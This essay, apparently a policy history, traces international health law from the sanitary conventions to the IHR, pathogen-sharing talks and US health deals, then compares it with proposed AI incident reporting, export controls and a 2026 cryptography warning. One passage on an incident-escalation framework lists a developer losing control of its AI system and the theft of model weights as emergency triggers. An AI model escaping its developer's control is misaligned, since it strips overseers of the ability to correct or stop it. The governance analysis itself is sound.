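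Le Moli draws on about 8,000 pages of conference proceedings and 76 documents from the 1995–2005 revision of the international rules. To reduce the risk of cherry-picking, she searched the digitised proceedings for the word "prevention" and its variants in French and English. Delegates consistently used it to mean preventing spread. Le Moli accepts that containment made sense against cholera and plague, which were already established among humans. Her argument avoids the genetic fallacy because she objects that governments kept containment after the science and the threats had changed, not that it is old.

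Le Moli's evidence of continuity leaves open whether governments in 2005 inherited their preference for containment and, if they did, whether the habit was colonial. They may have preferred containment because preventing animal diseases from reaching people could mean interfering with farms, forests and markets at home. If they considered prevention and rejected it, the old conferences would explain little about their choice. Le Moli finds that they largely neglected prevention, which fits an inherited habit better. To show that the habit was colonial, a historian would need evidence that containment still protected richer states at the expense of poorer ones. Covid-19 is a difficult case for that argument because it killed more than a million people in the United States.

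## What passed into World Health Organization law

The WHO took over the sanitary conventions in 1948, but it gave every state one vote in the World Health Assembly, its governing body, whereas the OIHP had given more votes to members that paid more. India, which British officials had represented at the conferences, now had the same formal say as Britain. Donors still have extra influence, because most of the WHO's budget comes from voluntary contributions and they can choose which programmes to support.

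A sanitary convention bound only the governments that ratified it, and some governments stayed bound by older conventions after newer ones were adopted. Regulations adopted by the World Health Assembly bind every member except those that object within a set period. The Assembly used this power to replace the conventions with a single text, the International Sanitary Regulations of 1951. It revised and renamed them as the International Health Regulations in 1969, rewrote them in 2005 and amended them in 2024.

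Equal votes meant little to people still living under colonial rule. *International Sanitary Regulations* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971) lists the states and territories that accepted a set of amendments from January 1957. Six of the first ten, including Aden and Angola, were colonies or protectorates. On the equivalent list for January 1971, when the 1969 regulations took effect, nine of the first ten were independent states.

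| Part of the old conventions | Regulations of 1951 and 1969 | Regulations of 2005, as amended in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report outbreaks | Kept, with reports going to the WHO | Kept and extended to any serious health event |
| Short list of diseases | Kept, falling from six to three | No longer limits what governments must report |
| Fixed maximum on restrictions | Kept | Replaced by a duty to justify stricter measures |
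| Special controls on the Hajj | Kept until 1957 | None |
| Foreign-run health councils | None | None |
| Health services | Common duties for ports and airports | Duties extended to disease surveillance across each country |

### Reporting and the list of diseases

The duty to report outbreaks has never lapsed. Under the 1969 text, reprinted in the United Nations Treaty Series as *International Health Regulations* (1971), a government had to notify the WHO by telegram or telex within 24 hours of learning of a first case. It had another 24 hours to define the infected area. It then had to report the source of the disease and the measures taken against it, and send new case and death figures at least once a week. Foreign diplomats, who had received this information automatically under the 1903 convention, could still request it.

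The 1969 regulations also ended the old difference between Egypt, where the rules set firm duties, and Europe, where they made recommendations. Every port and airport, in whatever country, had to provide clean drinking water, dispose of waste safely and control mosquitoes. The duty to provide a medical service covered only as many ports and airports "as practicable". No foreign board supervised compliance, and the WHO could investigate an outbreak only if the government concerned agreed.

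The choice of diseases changed much less. *An Awkward Fit* (Kirchhelle and Podolsky, 2022) argues that the focus on stopping individual germs at borders survived for most of the twentieth century. The 1951 list had six diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. (Kirchhelle and Podolsky list typhoid, a different disease, instead of typhus.) In 1969 governments dropped typhus and relapsing fever but did not add influenza, despite an ongoing influenza pandemic. Smallpox came off the list in 1981, after vaccination had eradicated it, leaving the same three diseases that delegates had discussed in 1851.

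Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, but no government had a duty to report it. The three reportable diseases, cholera, plague and yellow fever, by then occurred mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Whatever the reasons for keeping that list, most of the reporting therefore fell to governments in those regions.

Kirchhelle and Podolsky's main example, drug-resistant infections, suggests that one reason was habit. These infections killed an estimated 1.27 million people in 2019, in rich and poor countries alike, yet no binding agreement limits the use of antibiotics. Kirchhelle and Podolsky think the problem fits badly into a system built to stop one known germ at a time. If they are right, the old approach has left Europeans and Americans less protected too.

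### The end of the pilgrimage rules

The 1951 regulations still had two annexes on the pilgrimage to Mecca. One set health controls for pilgrims travelling to and from the Hejaz, and the other set hygiene standards for their ships and aircraft. In May 1956 the Assembly decided that special controls were "no longer required" and deleted both annexes, along with the legal definitions of "pilgrim" and "pilgrim ship", with effect from the start of 1957. By then Saudi Arabia had opened a large quarantine station of its own at Jeddah.

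When the Assembly abolished the rules for detaining pilgrims, governments promised to keep hygiene and accommodation on pilgrim ships and aircraft at least as good as the old rules had required. This preserved pilgrims' protection from shipowners.

One trace of the old suspicion remained, because the Assembly added "persons taking part in periodic mass congregations" to a clause in the regulations that let states subject migrants and seasonal workers to extra health measures. The United States accepted the change only with a reservation. It would not let other states use the clause to impose measures or charges that the 1951 text had not authorised, unless it had made a special agreement. Later versions also named nomads, whom the delegates of the 1890s had distrusted too. The 2005 regulations have no such clause, but Saudi Arabia still sets special rules for pilgrims, such as compulsory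 vaccination against meningitis.

### Any serious disease

Governments began revising the IHR in 1995, and an epidemic of a new lung disease, SARS, pushed them to finish. Chinese officials had played down SARS for months in the winter of 2002–03. They had not been required to report it because it was not on the regulations' list of diseases.

Under the 2005 regulations, officials assess whether a health event has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, carries a significant risk of spreading abroad, and carries a significant risk of leading other countries to restrict travel or trade. If any two of these are true, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also use reports from other sources, such as laboratories and news media, and ask the government to confirm them. Its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern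 and issue non-binding recommendations to states.

The aim of the rules has hardly changed since the 1903 conference. In the foreword to the 1969 regulations, it was "maximum security" against the spread of disease with "minimum interference" with world traffic. Under the 2005 text, governments are to protect health in ways that "avoid unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade".

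The duties inside each country are new. Every state had to build a system that could detect outbreaks anywhere on its territory, with a first deadline in 2012. This requirement addresses one of the stronger criticisms of the old conventions, that they required so little in the places where most of the victims lived.

The International Health Regulations require states to detect disease and respond to outbreaks, but they do not guarantee anyone treatment. The poorest states find this duty hardest to meet, and richer states promised to help only "to the extent possible". About a fifth of governments reported that they had met the first deadline. The arrangement does not protect only rich countries, since a laboratory in Malawi protects Malawians as well as Europeans, but a poor country can still report a new disease more easily than it can obtain a vaccine against it.

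### The travel bans after Omicron

When a new variant of the Covid-19 virus appeared in November 2021, South Africa had the kind of surveillance the regulations call for. Scientists there and in Botswana found the variant by sequencing samples, and South Africa reported it to the WHO on 24 November. The next evening Britain announced that it would suspend flights from South Africa and five nearby countries. On 26 November the WHO named the variant Omicron, and the European Union and the United States also announced restrictions. The American ban covered eight countries in southern Africa, six of which had not reported any cases, but left out Belgium and Israel, which had already reported cases.

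South Africa's foreign ministry said the travel bans amounted to punishing the country for "its advanced genomic sequencing". Tulio de Oliveira, who led much of that work, warned that cancelled flights could leave his laboratories short of chemicals. On 30 November, Dutch officials announced that they had found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, which meant the variant had been in Europe before South Africa reported it.

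There was a reasonable case for restrictions in the first few days. Nobody knew how severe Omicron was or how well vaccines worked against it, and infections around Johannesburg were rising steeply. Of about 600 passengers who landed in Amsterdam from South Africa on 26 November, 61 tested positive for Covid-19. Even a short delay might have given governments time to offer more booster doses. That case became much weaker once Omicron was spreading inside the countries that had imposed the bans. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month.

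On paper, the 1903 convention's limits on quarantine gave a country that reported cholera firmer protection than South Africa had. The regulations of 1951 and 1969 also described their measures as the maximum a state could require. Governments often ignored these limits. After cholera reached Peru in 1991 and plague broke out in the Indian city of Surat in 1994, other countries banned goods and stopped flights with no basis in the rules. Estimated losses were about $770 million for Peru and $1.7 billion for India.

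A fixed maximum also could not cover every disease, because nobody can choose the right number of days for a virus that does not exist yet. Article 43 of the 2005 regulations sets a general test instead. A government may go further than the WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds and no reasonably available alternative would protect its people as well with less disruption. If it turns travellers away or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must explain its reasons to the WHO. The WHO can ask it to reconsider, and the affected country can ask for talks.

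World Health Organization (WHO) law provides few remedies for unjustified travel bans. Arbitration needs the consent of both governments, and nobody can fine a state for such a ban or make it compensate the country that reported the outbreak. The WHO advised against blanket travel bans in November 2021, but governments kept them.

It is harder to show that such bans make governments hide outbreaks. South Africa kept publishing its findings, and a country that concealed a fast-moving variant would gain only a few days before someone else found it. But health ministers elsewhere saw what happened to South Africa, and a minister who expects a similar ban has a reason to wait for one more test before reporting an outbreak.

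Omicron is mixed evidence for the claim that a colonial pattern survived. The burden fell on African countries, including some without known cases, while the United States left alone European countries that had cases. This resembles the old distribution, but the old rule, which dated from the conferences, would have forbidden much of what governments did if they had obeyed it. South Africa suffered because that protection had become weaker.

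The WHO sent the latest amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR) to governments on 19 September 2024, and they took effect for most states a year later (WHO 2024). They add equity and solidarity to the principles of the IHR and create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". They also direct the WHO to help countries obtain health products, and set up a mechanism to coordinate funding and a committee to support implementation. They do not require rich states to pay a set amount or manufacturers to supply doses, and the committee cannot punish anyone. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

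### Indonesia's influenza samples

The sanitary conventions required governments to share news of disease. Vaccine makers often need the germ as well, or at least its genetic sequence. For decades, national laboratories had sent influenza viruses to a WHO network, which used them to track changes in the virus and choose vaccine strains.

Indonesia stopped sending its samples of H5N1, a deadly bird flu, in December 2006, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026). The dispute became public in early 2007. Indonesia was then the country worst affected by H5N1. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might be unable to obtain or afford.

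Indonesia's refusal to share influenza viruses put Indonesians at risk along with everyone else, because scientists abroad could no longer check whether the virus was becoming more dangerous. But it worked as a bargaining move. In 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which laboratories share influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that receive them sign contracts with the WHO. A vaccine maker can promise, for example, to donate a tenth of its output in a pandemic and reserve another tenth at affordable prices.

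This framework covers only influenza. When Covid-19 arrived, no manufacturer had signed a comparable contract for coronaviruses, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply.

### The Pandemic Agreement and the PABS talks

On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as the first of its kind and legally binding. Article 12 extends the bargain over influenza to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries would share samples and sequences quickly through the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their output available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation.

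Negotiators left the working details to an annex, which countries need before they can sign and ratify the Pandemic Agreement (WHO, 2026). The negotiators failed to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly of May 2026. By November, they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

The main dispute is over when a company becomes legally bound to give something in return for a sample or sequence. Developing countries want every user to sign a standard contract before receiving either. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) blames the delay largely on developed countries' reluctance to agree. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, but their report sets out the arguments country by country.

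Burkina Faso pointed to the limits of voluntary commitments during Covid-19. The African Group argued that contracts would come too late if companies signed them only after developing and patenting a product. Pakistan opposed anonymous access to sequences because nobody can enforce an obligation against an unknown user. Namibia objected to drafts that used "shall" for sharing pathogens and "where available" for sharing benefits. Its delegate said that accepting these drafts would mean having "written inequity into international law with our own hands".

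European governments mostly responded by calling for compromise. Norway said it wanted fairer access to vaccines and treatments along with strong research and development. Some states had proposed a hybrid system that would offer two ways to get access to pathogens, one with a contract and one without. Pakistan dismissed this as a way to protect the privileges of a few manufacturers.

Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO* that at the September 2026 negotiating round, many countries, especially developed ones, wanted governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The European Union worried that a government might not report such a pathogen because it posed no active risk. Other delegations replied that scientists sometimes discover new microbes in remote places where they threaten nobody, and that each country should assess the risk before reporting.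 A delegate from a developing country said that governments like his could not accept duties to share pathogens while developed countries refused access contracts and early benefits.

The 1903 convention offered countries limits on quarantine in return for reporting cholera. Countries that share pathogens now want vaccines and medicines in return. They understandably want that promise in a contract, after South Africa reported the Omicron variant in 2021 and other countries responded with travel bans.

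Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that contracts tied to access would give countries much leverage. James Love works for Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for affordable medicines, so he does not object to the goal. But he argues that a country seldom has exclusive control of a pathogen, and a company refused a sample can often get it elsewhere. European laboratories, for example, had Omicron within days. He also argues that restricting access would hinder the scientific collaboration needed to develop vaccines quickly, and that it may be impractical to prove which sample or sequence a manufacturer used. He would impose the obligation when governments authorise a product for sale, because manufacturers cannot avoid that step.

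Love is probably right about viruses that spread quickly around the world. But countries have more leverage in the first days of an outbreak, or when a disease stays in one region, as Ebola usually has. His alternative would also make poorer countries depend again on the governments that bought up the early Covid-19 vaccines, because the regulators that manufacturers most need to satisfy are in large, rich markets.

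The African negotiators' latest proposal addresses part of his objection. Manufacturers would have to set products aside regardless of where the pathogen came from, so nobody would need to trace its origin. But manufacturers would still have to sign a contract with the WHO first, and a company that could get the virus elsewhere might decline to sign.

### American health deals outside the WHO

The United States takes no part in these talks. It announced its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025 and left a year later. In between, the US State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) proposed working mainly through agreements with individual countries. One of its aims is to "stop outbreaks before they reach our shores". American officials would help partner countries detect an outbreak within seven days, start responding within 72 hours, and obtain genetic sequences or physical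 samples of the pathogen. In 1866, French delegates had likewise wanted precautions as close as possible to the source of cholera.

The strategy also makes a case that has little to do with protecting the United States. It credits PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme, with saving 26 million lives, but calculates that less than 40% of US health aid pays for supplies and frontline workers. Much of the rest goes to management and technical assistance, often through organisations that run their own systems alongside the national health service's. Under the new agreements, the United States would at first keep paying for all the supplies and frontline staff it already supports, and recipient governments would gradually take over. The State Department's example of success is a 2025 Ebola outbreak in Uganda, in which Ugandans were the people most at risk. Local staff contained it with the help of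 American-funded laboratories, and no case spread abroad.

African governments had their own reasons to sign. Semafor's *Kenya pushes back as US eyes more African health deals* (2025) suggests that many leaders wanted direct control over health budgets that foreign nonprofits had helped to manage. The United States had also closed USAID, its main aid agency, before the negotiations, which left gaps in African health services. Munga and Mosero's *Kenya’s Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (2026) reports that 22 African countries had signed within three months.

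Kenya signed the first agreement in December 2025. The United States promised it $1.6 billion, and Munga and Mosero put Kenya's own commitment at $850 million, for a total of about $2.5 billion. The terms allowed health data and information on pathogens to be shared for up to 25 years, even if the agreement ended sooner. The American embassy said it would receive only aggregated data that identified nobody, and that the agreement formalized existing practice. President William Ruto accused nonprofits that had worked on the earlier programmes of spreading misinformation, but gave no evidence.

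A Kenyan senator and a consumer group challenged the deal in court. The senator argued that the deal broke privacy and data protection laws and that parliament had not approved the spending. The High Court first suspended the parts on sharing health data and then the whole agreement. The court issued these interim orders to give the judges time to examine the case, and did not rule that the deal was unlawful.

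Zimbabwe rejected its agreement over data sharing. Zambian negotiators reportedly asked why they should commit to up to 25 years of data in exchange for five years of aid. The *New York Times* reported that the United States had explicitly tied a $1 billion health package for Zambia to access to the country's minerals. According to Human Rights Watch's *2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements*, the State Department had just posted five of its health agreements online and took them down after the story appeared.

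At least eleven countries have signed separate agreements on biological specimens. In July 2026 Public Citizen, an American consumer group that opposes the administration's approach, examined seven of them. It compared the American template with the PABS proposal of the Africa+ Group, made up of the WHO's Africa Group plus Egypt, Somalia and Sudan.

| Issue | Africa+ Group's proposal | American template |
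|---|---|---|
| Who receives specimens | Registered users who accept common terms | The US government and up to ten partners of its choice |
| What the country can expect | Access based on health need to a fifth of output in an emergency, half donated and half at cost | Priority once American needs are met, at the price the United States pays |
| Which products count | Relevant products, wherever the pathogen came from | Products based "primarily" on that country's specimens |
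| What binds manufacturers | A contract with the WHO | No contract with the country that supplied the specimens |

If a vaccine combined genetic material from several countries' samples, the United States could cite the word "primarily" to argue that it owed priority to none of them.

Some governments bargained for better terms. Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda will at least learn when the United States passes their specimens to others, but their agreements also drop the limit of ten partners. Uganda obtained a promise of access "proportional to country needs". Officials in Kenya and Tanzania say their countries signed no specimen agreement, and that Kenya chose joint testing instead.

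Public Citizen's comparison is slightly too favorable to the African proposal, because it sets signed agreements beside an opening position that other governments have not accepted. For pathogens other than influenza, no multilateral rule yet in force guarantees a country any product in return for its samples. The best offer a health minister has may be money for nurses and medicines this year and a weak promise of priority.

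The American deals resemble the old sanitary regime more closely than anything in current WHO law does, both in their aim and in the unequal strength of the two sides. They are poor evidence that the regime's rules survived, because the United States negotiated them outside the WHO, which inherited those rules. Unlike Egypt in 1892, African governments can also refuse the terms. Zimbabwe turned its deal down and a Kenyan court stopped another, though a country that refuses may lose money its clinics depend on.

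The deals could still weaken PABS, because a company that wanted to avoid a WHO contract could try to get its samples from Washington. The American template does let countries send specimens and data through shared international databases, and Public Citizen proposes that African governments agree to do so every time. That would help only if the databases made users accept binding terms, which governments in Geneva have yet to settle.

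## International AI rules modelled on health law, and whom they protect

Several researchers have proposed that governments handle dangerous AI much as the WHO's members handle outbreaks. Such a system would include some or all of four measures drawn from health law: companies or governments would report serious incidents, a shared scientific body would assess the risks, an international official or committee could declare an emergency, and governments could restrict access to a dangerous model or the chips that run it.

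Governments can adopt these parts separately, and by the end of 2026 they had made the most progress on restrictions. The United States controlled AI exports and China had drafted its own controls, but no general treaty required either country to warn others about a dangerous model. AI policy therefore looked more like quarantine before the 1890s, when each port set its own restrictions and no general convention in force required governments to report outbreaks.

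### Proposals that borrow from health law

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for deciding when an AI incident should become an international matter. An assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether existing law excludes it, as many laws exclude military uses. Some events then go straight to international escalation, even if nobody has been harmed yet. They include a model helping someone with a biological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer losing control of its system. The idea comes from the IHR, under which a government must report even a single case of smallpox.

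For other incidents, the assessor asks how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is reversible, and whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that other countries share. The assessor can then discard the incident, escalate it, or send an alert so that governments can share information or offer help.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. One of those three, a case of military targeting with AI, was discarded because the framework keeps existing legal exemptions. The sanitary delegates made a similar choice when they exempted warships. The military exemption is a large gap for a government that expects military AI to be used against it.

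Slow harm was also difficult to cover with rules modelled on health law. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harm has no first case to report. Tuberculosis posed much the same problem for the sanitary conventions, which left it out. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying financial regulators, who agree on a tolerable level of loss and step in when losses exceed it.

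Companies would do most of the reporting because they usually see an incident first. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already gives some companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a company quickly alert a government agency, if necessary over a round-the-clock phone line, and that the agency coordinate containment.

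Under these rules, companies report first to authorities in a few rich jurisdictions. A government elsewhere finds out only if those authorities tell it, and the company's duty to report does not guarantee that they will.

Thresholds written for rich places could also miss harm in poor ones. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, uses thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If an international regime copied the dollar threshold, an attack that wrecked a poor country's power grid might fall below it because the grid had cost less to build.

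*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows from epidemiology instead of law. It divides the life of a type of AI incident into six phases, by analogy with an infectious disease, and pairs them with measures such as early-warning monitoring, mandatory reporting and audits. An incident type can return to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working. Officials would need good records to tell which phase an incident type was in, and a country with nobody to record AI incidents would probably look safer than it was.

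Other proposals concern who would decide that there is an emergency. Under the IHR, a committee of outside experts advises the WHO's director-general, who makes the declaration. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) models a joint AI emergency response on that committee, within a system centred on the United Nations. Researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the work, and staff from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent contributed. The paper criticises export controls, which those companies have commercial reasons to oppose, but a UN-centred system would also give small countries a more regular way to influence the decision than they have in Washington or Beijing.

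Some writers would rather avoid a new institution. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, an opinion article, cites the IHR and the nuclear accident treaties to argue that governments already have the legal tools they need, and says they should agree in advance on how to use them. Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that the UN's office for digital technology could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Such protocols could take effect without a treaty, but governments could ignore them more easily than a treaty.

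Under these schemes, companies would pay to monitor their own models, and each government would pay for the staff and equipment to act on a warning. Everyone exposed to a dangerous model would in principle gain protection, but warnings would most help governments with cybersecurity agencies and spare money, just as the 2005 health regulations have worked best for countries that could afford laboratories.

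The proposals take the modern International Health Regulations (IHR) as their model. The comparison with the older sanitary conferences, a less comfortable precedent, does not come from the proposals.

### Early access and export controls in 2026

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which describes these events, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

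Early testing could protect people far beyond the United States, since a model that helps attackers can do damage anywhere. But foreign governments cannot easily judge whether the testing protects their people. US officials were still withholding details of the testing framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). By contrast, a shipowner in 1903 could read the sanitary convention and work out the longest delay he faced.

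The United States also restricted AI hardware. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

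China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

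One stated aim of the Chinese draft is to prevent misuse, and American officials also have security reasons for their rules. Each set of rules also helps one leading state keep its advantage over the other. Other governments did not vote on either, but a hospital or bank in their countries may lose access to a restricted model it relies on because of a decision in Washington or Beijing.

### Seats at the United Nations

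In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote, created two bodies for AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts that reports on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. The other is a regular dialogue open to all governments. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can order a company or a government to do anything.

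In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. Like the OIHP in Paris, the panel only provides information. Its seats are spread much more widely than the OIHP's were, though the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, opposed its appointment.

Fewer states take part in AI initiatives outside the UN. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent ones. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that Western governments and large companies set most of the rules, and that other countries then have to follow even rules that do not suit local conditions. Its example is the European Union's AI Act, because companies and governments elsewhere tend to adopt European standards to keep access to the European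 market.

Okolo and Raji also give reasons why equal seats might not bring equal influence. The United States has almost half the world's data centres, while only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. Many specialists from poorer countries move abroad for better pay and equipment. A delegate from such a country may have a vote on a technical rule but nobody at home who can test a model and tell her whether the rule makes sense. Ottoman delegates were better placed because they brought doctors who could argue about cholera from their own records.

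Governments outside the leading states have also asked for things an emergency regime would not provide. The African Union seeks better infrastructure, training and research, as well as protection from harmful systems, in the AI strategy its executive council endorsed in July 2024. The strategy lists risks including electronic waste, pressure on water supplies, unemployment and the loss of African languages and knowledge. Okolo and Raji count about 13 African countries that had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025.

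In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution introduced by China on helping countries build AI capacity, and the secretary-general later reported on voluntary ways to fund this capacity building. China has also proposed a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Developing countries may get more help if the United States and China compete for their support, but they could also face pressure to choose between two sets of rules written by others.

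### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Cryptography protects online payments, messages and passwords by relying on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Specialists have long expected quantum computers to solve some of these problems, so the American standards agency NIST has published replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. In 2026, AI gave governments a second reason to adopt these replacements quickly.

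In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates.

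They told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive American government networks and intercepts foreign communications, urged the operators of those networks to replace their cryptography faster. The operators already faced a deadline on 1 January (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Hours after the warning, Anthropic and OpenAI joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in supporting the NSA's call.

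Britain is the only other country known to have received a private briefing. Its National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. On 3 December, the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. He would not name the algorithms, and referred journalists to the NSA when they asked why the details were secret.

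*Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Australian officials also called for a faster switch. Germany's cybersecurity agency did too, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026). Either might have been responding to a private briefing or only to the public warning.

Everyone else had to piece the news together. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had announced a different, theoretical attack on standards meant for the quantum era, and many people confused the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger while cryptocurrency prices plunged. The public learned one of the more useful details from the press. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed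 a newspaper report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

Anyone who runs a vulnerable system will have to replace its cryptography. In *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Segal (2026) expects this to be expensive and disruptive, and to require new equipment. Small firms that use large cloud providers will get some of the improvements automatically, but he expects those with critical data on their own networks to struggle. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its 2030 deadline for its most important systems. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

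A government outside this circle might be able to afford to replace the cryptography in only one system next year. Its bank payments, passports and tax records may use different algorithms, and because it does not know which are weak, it cannot tell which system to fix first. It can list the algorithms it uses, press its suppliers for updates and adopt the post-quantum standards, which NIST publishes for anyone to use. It can also ask the US or British government for a private briefing, but no treaty entitles it to one.

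This government also has reason to worry that the NSA, which issued the warning, could in principle use an undisclosed weakness to read foreign messages, including ones it recorded earlier. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done so in this case, and the faster replacement it calls for would make such spying harder in future. But an outside government has to take that on trust, while Britain received information it could assess for itself.

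The decision to look for these weaknesses also rested with two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) reports that they continued testing despite earlier requests to stop expanding their encryption research. The companies argue that finding flaws early gives defenders time to act, and they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The argument about giving defenders time is a good reason to look for flaws, but it also supports telling more defenders about them, because only those who are told can use that time.

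### Comparing the two regimes

| Part | Sanitary conferences | AI measures and bodies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hazard | Mainly India and the Mecca pilgrimage, as most delegates saw it | Mainly laboratories in the United States and China |
| Place of controls | Egypt, the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf, with lighter checks in Europe | American laboratories before release, national export controls, and data centres abroad |
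| Cost | Shipowners, pilgrims, and the Egyptian and Ottoman treasuries | AI and chip companies, their customers, and everyone who must replace weak systems |
| Warning | From the infected state to the other parties | From a company to its own government, then to governments it chooses |
| Vote | European majority, with unequal Ottoman, Egyptian and Persian participation | None for outsiders on national controls, equal votes in the UN General Assembly |

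The largest difference is where the hazard comes from. European delegates could treat cholera as coming from elsewhere and try to stop it in Egypt, but the United States cannot do this with a model built in California. When the US government decided in June that two models were too risky to leave available, it had to act against an American company, which lost the use of its best products for 19 days.

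The difference weakens the colonial analogy, but British India is a closer parallel than Egypt. Britain resisted meaningful intervention there, so most of the precautions moved to Ottoman and Egyptian territory. Frontier AI also comes from states strong enough to refuse outside inspectors. If they do refuse, affected countries will again have to protect themselves, for example by replacing their cryptography without knowing what is wrong with it.

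The American chip rule already affects data centres outside both the United States and China, whose owners may have to find out more about their customers or give up some of their business. Egypt was in a similar position when an argument among larger powers led to checks on its territory. But data-centre owners have bought an American product and can look for another supplier, though perhaps a worse one. Egypt had less choice, because the canal crossed its territory and foreign officials sat on the board that ran its quarantine.

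China does not fit Egypt's role either, because it builds advanced models and writes its own export controls. Its dispute with the United States is more like the quarrel between Britain and France over control of Suez.

Under the 1903 convention, a government that found cholera had to tell all the other parties, including its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI gave their warnings to one government, which chose whom to tell next. The 1903 duty was broader on paper, although governments sometimes broke it, as Italy did in 1911. In 2026, most of the world could be left uninformed without any government breaking a rule.

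There is less sign so far of the kind of sorting seen at Suez, where officials treated travellers according to class as well as risk. A rule that let favoured governments use a powerful model while others waited could produce similar sorting. It should be judged by whether the waiting governments were more likely to misuse the model or lose control of it. The rule would resemble the Suez system much more closely if wealthy allies went first for commercial reasons.

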